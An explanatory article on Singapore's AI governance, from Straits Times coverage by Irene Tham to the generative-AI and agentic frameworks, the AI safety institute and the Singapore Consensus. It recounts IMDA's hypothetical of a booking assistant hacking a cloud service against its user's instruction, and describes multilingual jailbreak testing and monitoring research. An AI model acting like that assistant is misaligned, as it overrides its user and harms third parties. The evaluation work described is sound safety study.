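# Irene Tham on Singapore's generative AI governance and AI safety institutions

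## Irene Tham and The Straits Times' coverage of AI policy

Irene Tham is a journalist and columnist who oversees technology coverage at The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily newspaper. Since 2023 the Singapore government has adopted a second national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), issued voluntary guidance on generative AI, designated an AI safety institute and taken part in the international AI summits. The Straits Times has reported on all of this, often in articles by journalists other than Tham.

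Generative AI produces text, images, audio or other content from patterns learned in training data. Older systems mostly did narrower jobs. The Straits Times explainer *The different AI systems that have emerged over the last seven decades* (Koh, 2026) gives spam filters, the Siri assistant on iPhones and fraud detection at banks as examples from before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Singapore has no dedicated AI law. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it relies on case law and on guidance from ministries and agencies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that develops and regulates the infocomm and media sectors, writes most of that guidance. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, develops tools for testing AI systems and co-wrote the guidance on generative AI.

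IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, had already issued a general Model AI Governance Framework, which is also voluntary. The framework's definition of AI, as quoted by The Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession, covers technologies that try to simulate human traits such as reasoning and learning. It lists predictions, recommendations and classifications as example outputs, but not essays or pictures, which is unsurprising because the framework was first published in 2019. The Generative AI Framework of May 2024 is a separate document.

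### Tham's career

Tham has covered technology since 1999, according to her biography at TechLaw.Fest, a Singapore conference on law and technology. She began at CNET in Asia, reporting on technology developments in the region, then spent a few years in Singapore covering technology management and business for Fairfax Business Media, an Australian-based publisher. She joined The Straits Times as a technology reporter in 2007. *Irene Tham*, a short profile from the Global Inclusive Growth Summit, is the source for her time at Fairfax. It also has the fullest description of her present job, though it gives no formal title. She oversees the newspaper's technology coverage and writes regular columns on how technology is shaping the world. The profile is undated but fairly recent, since it names Ziff Davis as CNET's owner, and Ziff Davis bought CNET in 2024.

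Tham's TechLaw.Fest biography lists her subjects as data privacy, cyber security, AI and smart cities. A nearly identical biography from the National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains journalists, includes telecoms companies but not AI. Neither is dated, so they don't show when she began covering AI.

All three biographies mention the same story, "Public servants' computers to have no Net access", which the newspaper published on 8 June 2016. To protect its networks, the government had decided to cut off internet access on public servants' work computers, about 100,000 machines, from May 2017. Staff who needed the web would have to use separate machines or their own devices. Singapore Press Holdings, which then owned the newspaper, gave Tham its Story of the Year award for its English, Malay and Tamil titles. Because the award came from her employer, it is weak evidence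 of how outsiders judged the work. The story is still a useful example of how Tham covers government technology policy, because she explained to the public how a security decision about the state's own computers would affect the people who used them.

The Infocomm Development Authority, then in charge of government computing, was split up later in 2016. Its government technology work went to a new agency, GovTech, and the rest merged with the media regulator to form IMDA.

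### Who wrote what

Tham is both an editor and a writer, so it is easy to credit her with too much. She is responsible for the reporting in news stories under her own name, but the opinions in them may belong entirely to the ministers and executives she quotes. Reporters on her desk are responsible for the reporting in their own stories, and readers cannot tell from a published article whether an editor in her position commissioned it, rewrote half of it or never touched it. In a signed opinion column, the writer argues for her own view.

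*Singapore's shops and restaurants scoring quick wins with AI* (Lee, 2026) is a news report from the technology section, which Tham oversees. Lee described how the operator of Fico, a beachside Italian restaurant, had avoided overbooking for fear of long waits, then changed its approach in May 2026 after using AI to work out how to fill its tables more often. The headline is positive about AI's effect on small businesses, but the article does not establish whether Tham shares that view.

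Goh Yan Han reported on the draft of the Generative AI Framework, Zhaki Abdullah on the final version, and Mike Yeo on Singapore's AI safety pact with Britain. Their reports are evidence of what the newspaper told its readers about those events, but neither they nor Koh's explainer is evidence of Tham's views.

Opinion pieces need sorting too, because the opinion section has its own editor, Lin Suling (The Straits Times, *Lin Suling*), and also takes work from outside the newsroom. *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (Yeong, 2024), published on 26 August, presented Singapore's approach as giving equal weight to AI adoption and consumer protection. It also raised unresolved problems for policymakers, including how copyright and data protection law apply to web scraping, and the opacity of the algorithms that assign jobs to gig workers. Yeong Zee Kin had helped to run Singapore's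 regulation as a senior official at both IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission.

The section label can mislead in another way. The Straits Times' *'Close to the Terminator narrative'* (2026), published on 6 June 2026, sits under "Opinion" but opens like a reported feature, in a university classroom where a student compares AI researchers to Oppenheimer. It is mainly about the prospect of AI systems that build more powerful versions of themselves. Industry leaders think this may be close, and safety experts think the world is unprepared for it. Financial Times journalists Tim Bradshaw and Cristina Criddle wrote the article, and The Straits Times' publisher does not own the copyright.

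Ten days later Tham gave her opinion on much the same subject under her own name. *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* (Tham, 2026) responds to a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It mainly argues that the company's warning should be taken seriously even though nobody is likely to agree to a pause, and that the remaining remedies are binding rules or compulsory model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves.

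The column is also about the United States, China and the European Union, and does not mention Singapore's own AI policies. It is good evidence of what Tham thought in June 2026 about a pause, but it doesn't show what she thinks of National AI Strategy 2.0 or the Generative AI Framework. She writes columns regularly, so a single one is a small sample of her views.

### Ownership and public money

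The Straits Times first appeared on 15 July 1845 and has the widest circulation of any newspaper in Singapore. Its owner, SPH Media Trust, is a not-for-profit company that took over the newspaper business of the listed company Singapore Press Holdings in December 2021. The trust's first chairman, Khaw Boon Wan, was a cabinet minister until 2020. In February 2022 Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, told Parliament that the government would give the trust up to S$180 million a year for five years. Newspapers in Singapore also need a government permit to publish.

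Some people, as well as money, move between government and the press. Lin, the opinion editor, worked in the defence and finance ministries before becoming a journalist and founding the commentary section at CNA, a Singapore broadcaster.

The connection is unusually direct for AI policy because Teo's ministry was also the parent ministry of IMDA, which co-wrote the Generative AI Framework. The reporters who covered the framework in 2024 worked for a publisher that received public money from that ministry. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the newspaper's accounts of government policy against the policy documents and critics independent of both the newspaper and the government.

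It doesn't follow that anyone softened a particular story. Showing that would take more specific evidence, such as a serious criticism circulating at the time that the newspaper's reports consistently left out. Tham's omission of Singapore from her June 2026 column is weak evidence, because the column was about who could halt the most advanced AI research, and she had an obvious reason to concentrate on the countries that lead it. Her 2016 report is also little evidence against softening, because she wrote it more than five years before the public funding began, and reporting a government decision is different from criticising one.

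## The national AI strategy and the framework for generative AI

Tham is not known to have written about National AI Strategy 2.0 or the Generative AI Framework, but her colleagues have. Goh's *S'pore proposes new governance framework for generative AI* (2024) and Abdullah's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* cover the framework, and Lee Li Ying's *How Singapore Tackles AI Risks* (2025) covers the strategy.

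### National AI Strategy 2.0

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the strategy on 4 December 2023 at a conference dinner in Singapore's National Gallery. It updated the first strategy, from 2019. In his speech, *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy* (Wong, 2023), he said the government had consulted more than 300 experts and organisations.

The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) is mostly economic policy. It has three "systems" containing ten "enablers", which are roughly the things the government thinks an AI economy needs. It lists fifteen actions under the enablers for the following three to five years.

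| System | Enabler | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity drivers | Industry | 1. Attract AI centres of excellence; 2. Strengthen AI start-ups |
| | Government | 3. Make public services more productive |
| | Research | 4. Update national research plans |
| People and communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI researchers and developers; 6. Raise the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 |
| | Capabilities | 7. Spread AI among businesses; 8. Train workers sector by sector |
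| | Placemaking | 9. Open a physical site for the AI community |
| Infrastructure and environment | Compute | 10. Increase high-performance computing |
| | Data | 11. Build data services and privacy technology; 12. Open up government data |
| | Trusted environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose; 14. Raise security standards |
| | Leader in thought and action | 15. Make Singapore an international partner on AI |

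Action 6 has the only numerical target. Wong used "practitioners" to mean data and machine learning scientists and engineers, and he promised to more than triple their number by training locals and admitting foreigners. The starting figure of about 4,500 comes from a Straits Times report, *Singapore updates AI strategy with aim to contribute globally valuable breakthroughs*, which the Economic Development Board, a government agency, republished.

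Action 13 is the main one for AI governance. The government promised to update its governance frameworks for new risks, including those of generative AI, and to set out clear responsibilities for each company in the AI supply chain. It would also develop a local industry for testing and certifying AI, and give regulators a common platform to share their experience. Rules would vary with risk. For example, the strategy contrasts AI that improves a video game with AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire. The government made only a weak commitment on legislation, saying it would "consider" updates to broader standards and laws.

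Action 15 starts from the observation that the United States and China dominate AI and that countries had not yet agreed on principles for governing it. Singapore planned to begin with small agreements, either between two governments or with leading companies, and use them to prepare for wider ones. It also offered training and advice to the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, a United Nations group that it convenes. Abdullah reported that this work included a playbook on AI governance, which Singapore was writing with Rwanda.

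On 20 May 2026 the government published an update on the strategy's progress. It reports "good momentum" towards the target of 15,000 practitioners over five years and describes several training schemes, but gives no current count, so the update doesn't show whether the target is on course. The government now puts more weight on people who aren't AI specialists, and plans to help 100,000 workers over three years become "AI bilingual", meaning expert in their own field and able to apply AI to it.

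Some of the other actions have better numbers. More than 70 companies have opened AI centres of excellence in Singapore, and over 73,000 public officers use Pair, the government's own AI assistant, each month. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5% among small and medium-sized firms and from 44.0% to 62.5% among larger ones. These last figures are the most informative because they measure use across the economy. But they cover only the first year or so of the strategy. Businesses in many countries were taking up ChatGPT and its rivals then, so it's hard to know how much of the rise was due to the government.

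Under action 13, the government can cite frameworks for generative AI and for AI agents, and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The financial regulator has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, and the health authorities have updated theirs. Under action 15, the government lists partnerships with the United States, China, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and its leadership of a working group on AI governance in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It has clearly been active on both actions, but whether it has met them is harder to say, because they were worded so loosely that almost any steady activity would count.

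### From the 2019 framework to the 2024 text

Singapore released its general Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition in January 2020, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). Both editions covered what officials now call traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applicants.

In June 2023, IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the company Aicadium published a discussion paper on generative AI. They thought the technology worsened existing risks, such as bias, and created new ones, such as copyright infringement and hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible but false statements. IMDA and the foundation opened a public consultation on a draft framework on 16 January 2024 (Data Protection Report, *Singapore proposes governance framework for generative AI*, 2024), six weeks after the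 launch of the national strategy. Goh reported that Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, presented the draft as part of Singapore's contribution to a global conversation.

The final text came out on 30 May 2024 as the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those who gave feedback, along with the US Department of Commerce and trade bodies for the film and recording industries. IMDA and the foundation kept the 2020 edition's principles and extended them to generative AI in the third of the new framework's nine areas.

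### The nine areas

The first area, accountability, concerns the companies behind an AI product: the developer that trains the model, the cloud provider that hosts it and the deployer that offers an application to users. IMDA and the foundation want each company's responsibility to match how much it controls. They borrow the idea from cloud computing, where providers and customers divide up security tasks in advance. Developers should lead in dividing responsibility because they know their models best. For unforeseen harm, the framework suggests indemnities, insurance and more flexible laws.

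The framework assigns most of the work on data to governments. They should explain how existing privacy law applies to training data and arrange talks between copyright owners and AI companies. Developers should check the quality of their data, label it consistently and remove inappropriate content. IMDA and the foundation describe the dispute over training on copyrighted work without taking a side.

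Trusted development and deployment is the most practical area. Developers and deployers should assess the risks of each use, filter harmful inputs and outputs, and reduce false answers by linking the model to reliable documents. They should also publish something like a food label, covering:

- the data used and how the developer processed it
- the training infrastructure
- the results of evaluations
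- safety measures
- known risks and limitations
- intended uses
- the protection of users' data

Governments might set a risk threshold above which models would face additional oversight. Models are usually evaluated with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. IMDA and the foundation write that both methods "still fall far short" of a robust assessment.

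The framework's fourth area, incident reporting, follows cybersecurity practice. Developers should let outsiders report weaknesses, then fix and publish them within a set period, typically 90 days in the software industry. Companies also need an internal process for reporting and fixing incidents, and in serious cases may have to notify the public and the government. The framework doesn't define a serious case or set a deadline for notification.

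For testing and assurance, companies should voluntarily use outside testers, much as they use auditors. Industry bodies and governments should help train more testers, agree on common methods and eventually accredit those who are competent and independent.

Under security, developers should consider attacks at every stage of building a system. New tools may be needed, including filters for malicious prompts and forensic methods for finding harmful code hidden in a model.

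Content provenance is information about where a picture, recording or text came from. Developers can embed invisible watermarks or attach a cryptographically protected record of edits. But at the time, only the company that embedded a watermark could read it, and people can strip provenance information from a file. Governments should therefore work with publishers and social media platforms on displaying this information, and help the public understand it.

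The eighth area is research on safety and alignment, which means making models act according to human intentions and values. IMDA and the foundation note that AI companies do most alignment research. The two organisations ask governments to invest more and to cooperate through their AI safety institutes. The research would cover better training methods and tests of finished models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without human help.

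Under the last area, AI for the public good, governments should teach people to use AI safely, help small firms adopt it, improve public services and retrain workers. Developers and equipment makers should work on reducing energy use. This area has little to do with controlling risk.

Much of this is advice from one part of government to policymakers in general. Linklaters' *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024* similarly distinguishes guidance that companies can already follow from policy recommendations that would matter only if governments adopted them.

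### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank in Singapore builds a customer chatbot on another company's model. A customer asks whether she can close a fixed deposit early without losing interest. The chatbot wrongly tells her that she can, and she loses several thousand dollars.

Under the framework, the model company and the bank would do much of the work before the chatbot launches. The model company would tell the bank how it had tested the model, what the model was for and how often the model was likely to invent facts. They would agree on who handles which risks. The bank would then assess this particular use, connect the chatbot to the bank's current terms and conditions, and test it with questions about the bank's products. The bank might pay an outside firm to repeat the tests. It would also give customers and researchers a way to report mistakes.

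Once the customer complained, the bank would correct the chatbot, tell the model company and check whether other customers had received the same answer. If many had, it would consider informing the authorities and the public. The earlier agreement between the companies should help settle which of them pays. The indemnities that some developers offered in 2024 probably wouldn't help, since the framework's example of what they cover is copyright claims, a much clearer risk than bad financial advice.

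None of this is mandatory under the framework. If the model company withholds its test results or the bank skips the outside test, neither will be fined under the framework. It also gives the customer no right to compensation and doesn't provide anyone to hear her complaint.

She does have rights under ordinary law. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff about civil liability for AI agents in Singapore. Contract and negligence law apply to chatbots too. The customer has a contract with the bank and may be able to sue on it. She could also sue in negligence if she can show that the bank owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The bank may have a disclaimer, but Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and Consumer Protection (Fair Trading)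 Act limit the effect of some disclaimers.

A claim against the model company would be much harder. She probably has no contract with it, and she generally can't enforce the bank's contract. She would have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the bank's set-up or the wording of her question, and the two companies hold most of the evidence. Singapore's strict product liability rules, which don't require proof of fault, do not cover losses from AI. I expect few customers would get as far as hiring an expert over a few thousand dollars.

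### AI agents and legal responsibility

If the chatbot could close the deposit itself, it would be an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a user's goal. Teo announced a separate voluntary framework for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from her ministry. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

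IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it can decide what to do. A deployer can limit either. A bank, for example, could let its agent read account details but not change them, or let it make small transfers but require staff to approve large ones. IMDA asks deployers to limit risks in this way, make particular people accountable, test and monitor agents, and tell users what the agents can do.

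Human approval is useful only if the person is paying attention. People tend to over-trust a system that has worked well before, and an employee who has approved 500 correct transfers may barely read the next one. The May 2026 version therefore suggests monitoring how often staff override an agent and how long they take to respond.

IMDA's paper on legal responsibility covers what happens when such precautions fail. In its main example, Alice asks an AI assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The assistant needs her personal details, but the cloud service that stores them is down. The assistant hacks into the service, disrupts it and exposes other people's data, even though Alice had told it to ask her before doing anything high-impact.

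Negligence law may not provide an answer, because everyone involved may have taken reasonable care. The victims' best argument is that courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it happened. A company whose trading agent steals from other accounts might then be liable, since financial loss was a foreseeable result of letting it trade. It is less clear that anyone should expect a booking assistant to cause harm by hacking.

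Some members of the group favoured strict liability, under which victims would not need to prove fault. Others worried that it would expose companies to unlimited claims and treat careful and careless developers alike. Possible compromises included capping damages and limiting the rule to high-risk uses. Most members thought that the existing common law could deal with many cases, though claimants would struggle to prove theirs. The paper makes no policy recommendations.

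### The case for voluntary guidance

Wong defended Singapore's approach when he launched the strategy. He argued that AI is too general for regulators to predict its uses or keep up with them, and that licensing only systems whose makers could prove them harmless would probably stifle innovation. But he also argued against leaving companies alone, saying that governments had done that with social media and everyone was now suffering the consequences.

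The agents framework is a good example of the flexibility he wanted. IMDA issued a revised version four months after the first, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. Parliament would have found it hard to amend a statute that quickly.

Another argument is that Singapore is a small market that depends on foreign technology companies, and guidance that fits with other countries' rules is cheaper for them to follow. Wong cited work with the United States to make the two countries' frameworks compatible. *Governing Intelligence*, a scholarly article on Singapore's approach, attributes the country's reliance on non-binding rules partly to an effort to find a path between competing great powers.

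One objection to voluntary guidance is that it carries no penalties. A bank that pays for outside testing has a cost that a careless competitor avoids, and customers may not be able to tell the two apart. *Shaping robust governance of AI* (2024), an opinion article in the Singapore newspaper Business Times, acknowledged soon after the framework's release that citizens wanted more protection from AI risks.

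Defenders can reply that companies using AI still have to obey the law. IMDA says that data protection, consumer protection and intellectual property statutes apply whether or not a person acts through an AI system. The guidance might also gain some indirect legal force if courts came to treat it as evidence of what a reasonable company does.

I think this reply is right but incomplete. Suing after harm occurs is a poor substitute for a duty to test or disclose beforehand, especially when the companies hold the evidence. IMDA's group itself suggested studying record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions that would make claims easier to prove. Wong's objection to licensing hardly applies to measures like these, because a company can keep records and report serious incidents without first proving that its product is harmless.

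In its May 2026 update, the government said it had found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first, but would "not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". It was also assessing whether Singapore needed "horizontal" AI legislation, which would apply across all sectors.

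## The AI safety institute and Singapore's part in the AI summits

Tham does not appear to have written about Singapore's AI safety institute or the international AI summits under her own name. Yeo reported on the pact with Britain, and Tham's colleagues Sarah Koh and Lee Li Ying covered agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft in 2026.

### From research centre to safety institute

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that studies and tests the safety of AI systems. Britain set up the first one in November 2023. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.

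Josephine Teo launched the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The centre focused on "trust technologies", such as methods for analysing data without exposing it and tools for checking whether an AI system performs as expected. According to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022), the centre received S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government research funder. Nanyang Technological University hosts it. The centre was also meant to train 100 researchers and give companies a place to experiment with sharing data.

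According to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024. That was the second day of the AI summit in Seoul. A British government press release from the day before had already included Singapore among the countries with an institute.

The S$50 million dates from 2022 and funds the whole centre, so it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety. Britain's institute has a narrower role but started with £100 million, more than three times as much.

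The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes itself as a partnership. IMDA is the agency in overall charge. It develops policy and deals with foreign governments and their institutes, while the centre leads the research and shares the technical work with IMDA. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* gives the institute four areas, and the Digital Trust Centre lists projects that show roughly what they involve:

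- **Testing and evaluation:** automated red teaming of large models, including those that produce images or speech
- **Safe model design, development and deployment:** reducing hallucinations and making models "unlearn" harmful material
- **Content assurance:** watermarks, ways to tell human writing from a machine's, and methods for tracing harmful content to its creator
- **Governance and policy:** scientific advice for the officials who write AI guidance

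Some of the listed projects, such as the work on verifiable computation, look like ordinary computer science that the centre matched to its new role afterwards. The institute's later work is more distinctive. It worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and "cognitive offloading", in which people let a machine do their thinking.

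### Powers and access to models

The institute's published functions are research, testing and cooperation. They don't include ordering a company to hand over a model, delaying a release or fining anyone. Its access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore depends on what developers agree to.

Singapore signed two such agreements in 2026. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June. The agreement came amid alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic signed its own memorandum on 14 October as it opened an office in Singapore. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reported that the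 company promised technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) adds that the agreement covers incident response.

A promise of technical exchanges is weaker than a right to test each model before release. The Anthropic agreement is also with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), and it is unclear how much of the work will reach the institute.

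The government is also trying to get private firms to do more testing. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) announced a scheme to accredit outside testers, because companies that deploy AI kept asking whom they could trust. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, she compared this kind of testing to IKEA's, which lets parents buy a couch knowing that the company has tested it with perhaps 25,000 jumps. She argued that users of AI can't reasonably be expected to impose safety conditions for themselves.

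### Testing two models in ten languages

The institute's best-documented work is a joint exercise to test whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore led it, with government institutes or offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Teo presented early results in Paris in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

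The teams tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The English test set had 699 prompts on five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking. Jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards, accounted for 251 of the prompts. The teams included some harmless prompts to see whether the models would refuse those too.

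Translators and translation software then put the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them all through Moonshot, its open-source testing tool. A third language model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not and recorded whether the model had refused. People at the participating institutes also marked the answers. Where their verdict differed from the judge's, the human verdict counted.

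On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English scores in all of them. They were weakest on jailbreaking prompts, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The gap between the two models in Kiswahili reached 31 percentage points in some categories.

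On privacy, English was less safe than the best other language, scoring about 8% lower for one model and about 14% lower for the other.

The findings about the judge may be more useful, since developers often use one model to grade another. Its verdicts differed from people's in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address. The tested model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, then recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to encourage the test.

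The results are rough because they come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. Canada's team translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese, none of them on jailbreaking. It wrote them for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. The exercise also tested only two models and did not cover the dangers that worry governments most about frontier models, such as help with biological weapons.

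*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of AI evaluation in Africa, classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration" because Singapore built the tools and led the analysis, while Kenya marked results from Singapore's platform and had no documented say in the choice of models or measures. The criticism is fair about who was in charge but weaker on access, because both models were free to download, although Kenya would still have needed computers to run them. Vij and colleagues also report that discussions among the institutes changed the marking scheme, for example by adding a "not applicable" label for odd cases.

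The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can be less effective in other languages. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

### Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, joined by video at the invitation of his British counterpart, Rishi Sunak. Singapore and the other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised the risks of frontier AI and called for international cooperation on them. EDB's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023) quotes Lee welcoming Britain's new institute and its cooperation with Singapore on safety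 testing.

At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, Singapore, nine other countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on AI safety science. The signatories included the United States but not China. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, they agreed to share information about models and their risks, and to make their technical work compatible.

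The network started work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Singapore became co-lead of its work on testing and in that role ran the language exercise. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which now coordinates the network, attributed the change to its "evolving priorities". Britain had already renamed its own body the AI Security Institute, while Singapore has kept "safety" in its institute's name.

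Singapore signed two bilateral agreements in the month the network began. On 6 November Teo and Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of cooperation. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists the memorandum's four areas as safety research, global norms, information sharing and AI testing. The two countries planned to develop testing frameworks together and share knowledge between their institutes.

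The arrangement with the European Union followed on 20 November. It connects IMDA with the European Commission's technology department and the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under European law. Roy Choudhury reported in *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance AI safety* that the two sides would develop benchmarks, do joint research and assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models. Progress since then is hard to measure. According to MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting*, the two sides later "reaffirmed the willingness" to carry out the arrangement and said they would keep exploring exchanges on evaluating language models.

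Teo announced three pieces of work at the Paris summit in February 2025, which GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes. One was the language exercise, and another was a pilot scheme that paired testing companies with businesses already using generative AI. The third was a report on a red teaming contest in which more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Singapore's own SEA-LION. Singapore also signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

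At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Singapore, Malaysia, the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took part in a session on coordinating AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises their discussion of safety measures falling behind the technology. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's head, argued for more transparency and incident reporting. At a forum on China in September, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, similarly suggested that countries with different regulations could still agree on evaluation and incident reporting, as reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026).

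### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's most ambitious attempt to bring rivals together was a conference on AI safety research that it hosted outside the summits on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 people from 11 countries. The conference produced Song, Xue and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides technical research into three areas.

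Risk assessment is the study of how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it. Development covers deciding what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening if it goes wrong.

The areas overlap. For instance, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could count as part of a system's design or as an outside control, depending on where one draws the system's boundary.

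A committee of eight researchers based the first draft on the *International AI Safety Report*, which 33 governments had backed, and on existing research agendas. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It sent the draft to everyone attending, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Chinese universities and laboratories.

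"Consensus" here means broad agreement among researchers, who contributed as individuals. The document does not bind any company or government. It also leaves out AI policy, where agreement would have been much harder. Song and colleagues concentrate on research that competitors gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

The follow-up meeting took place in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They made societal resilience, previously a small part of control, a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. New models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were only 3 to 12 months behind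 the best closed ones.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include giving an agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable and being able to interrupt it.

Staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance attended the second meeting, as did staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. People from a Chinese state research academy, the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, and the EU AI Office also took part, but the contributor list includes nobody from a US federal agency.

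Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a research agenda. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Singapore can't provide much of either for companies based abroad.

### How much a small state can do

In her May 2026 speech, Teo argued that Singapore could offer expertise in governance and cybersecurity, and a complicated city in which to test AI systems. She acknowledged that it could not outspend the biggest investors and might never control the frontier, but said small countries acting together could influence international standards.

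Roy Choudhury reported in *Singapore reiterates commitment to use AI to improve lives* that she had used aviation as an analogy in Paris the year before. Singapore owns no aircraft technology, she said, yet it has become an air hub with a maintenance and manufacturing industry around it.

Lam Kwok Yan, who directs the Digital Trust Centre, adds that most people see Singapore as "a neutral, trusted partner". He was speaking in IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026), so this is partly self-praise. Miro Plueckebaum, who runs the non-governmental Singapore AI Safety Hub, wrote a September 2026 article on how Singapore could help to pace AI development. The Business Times' *Miro Plueckebaum* presents it with a similar claim, that the country's institutions suit it to be a convenor and testbed. Plueckebaum contributed to both versions of the Consensus, so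 he isn't disinterested either. The attendance lists are better evidence, because they show Huawei and OpenAI staff working on the same safety document in 2026, which few places could have arranged.

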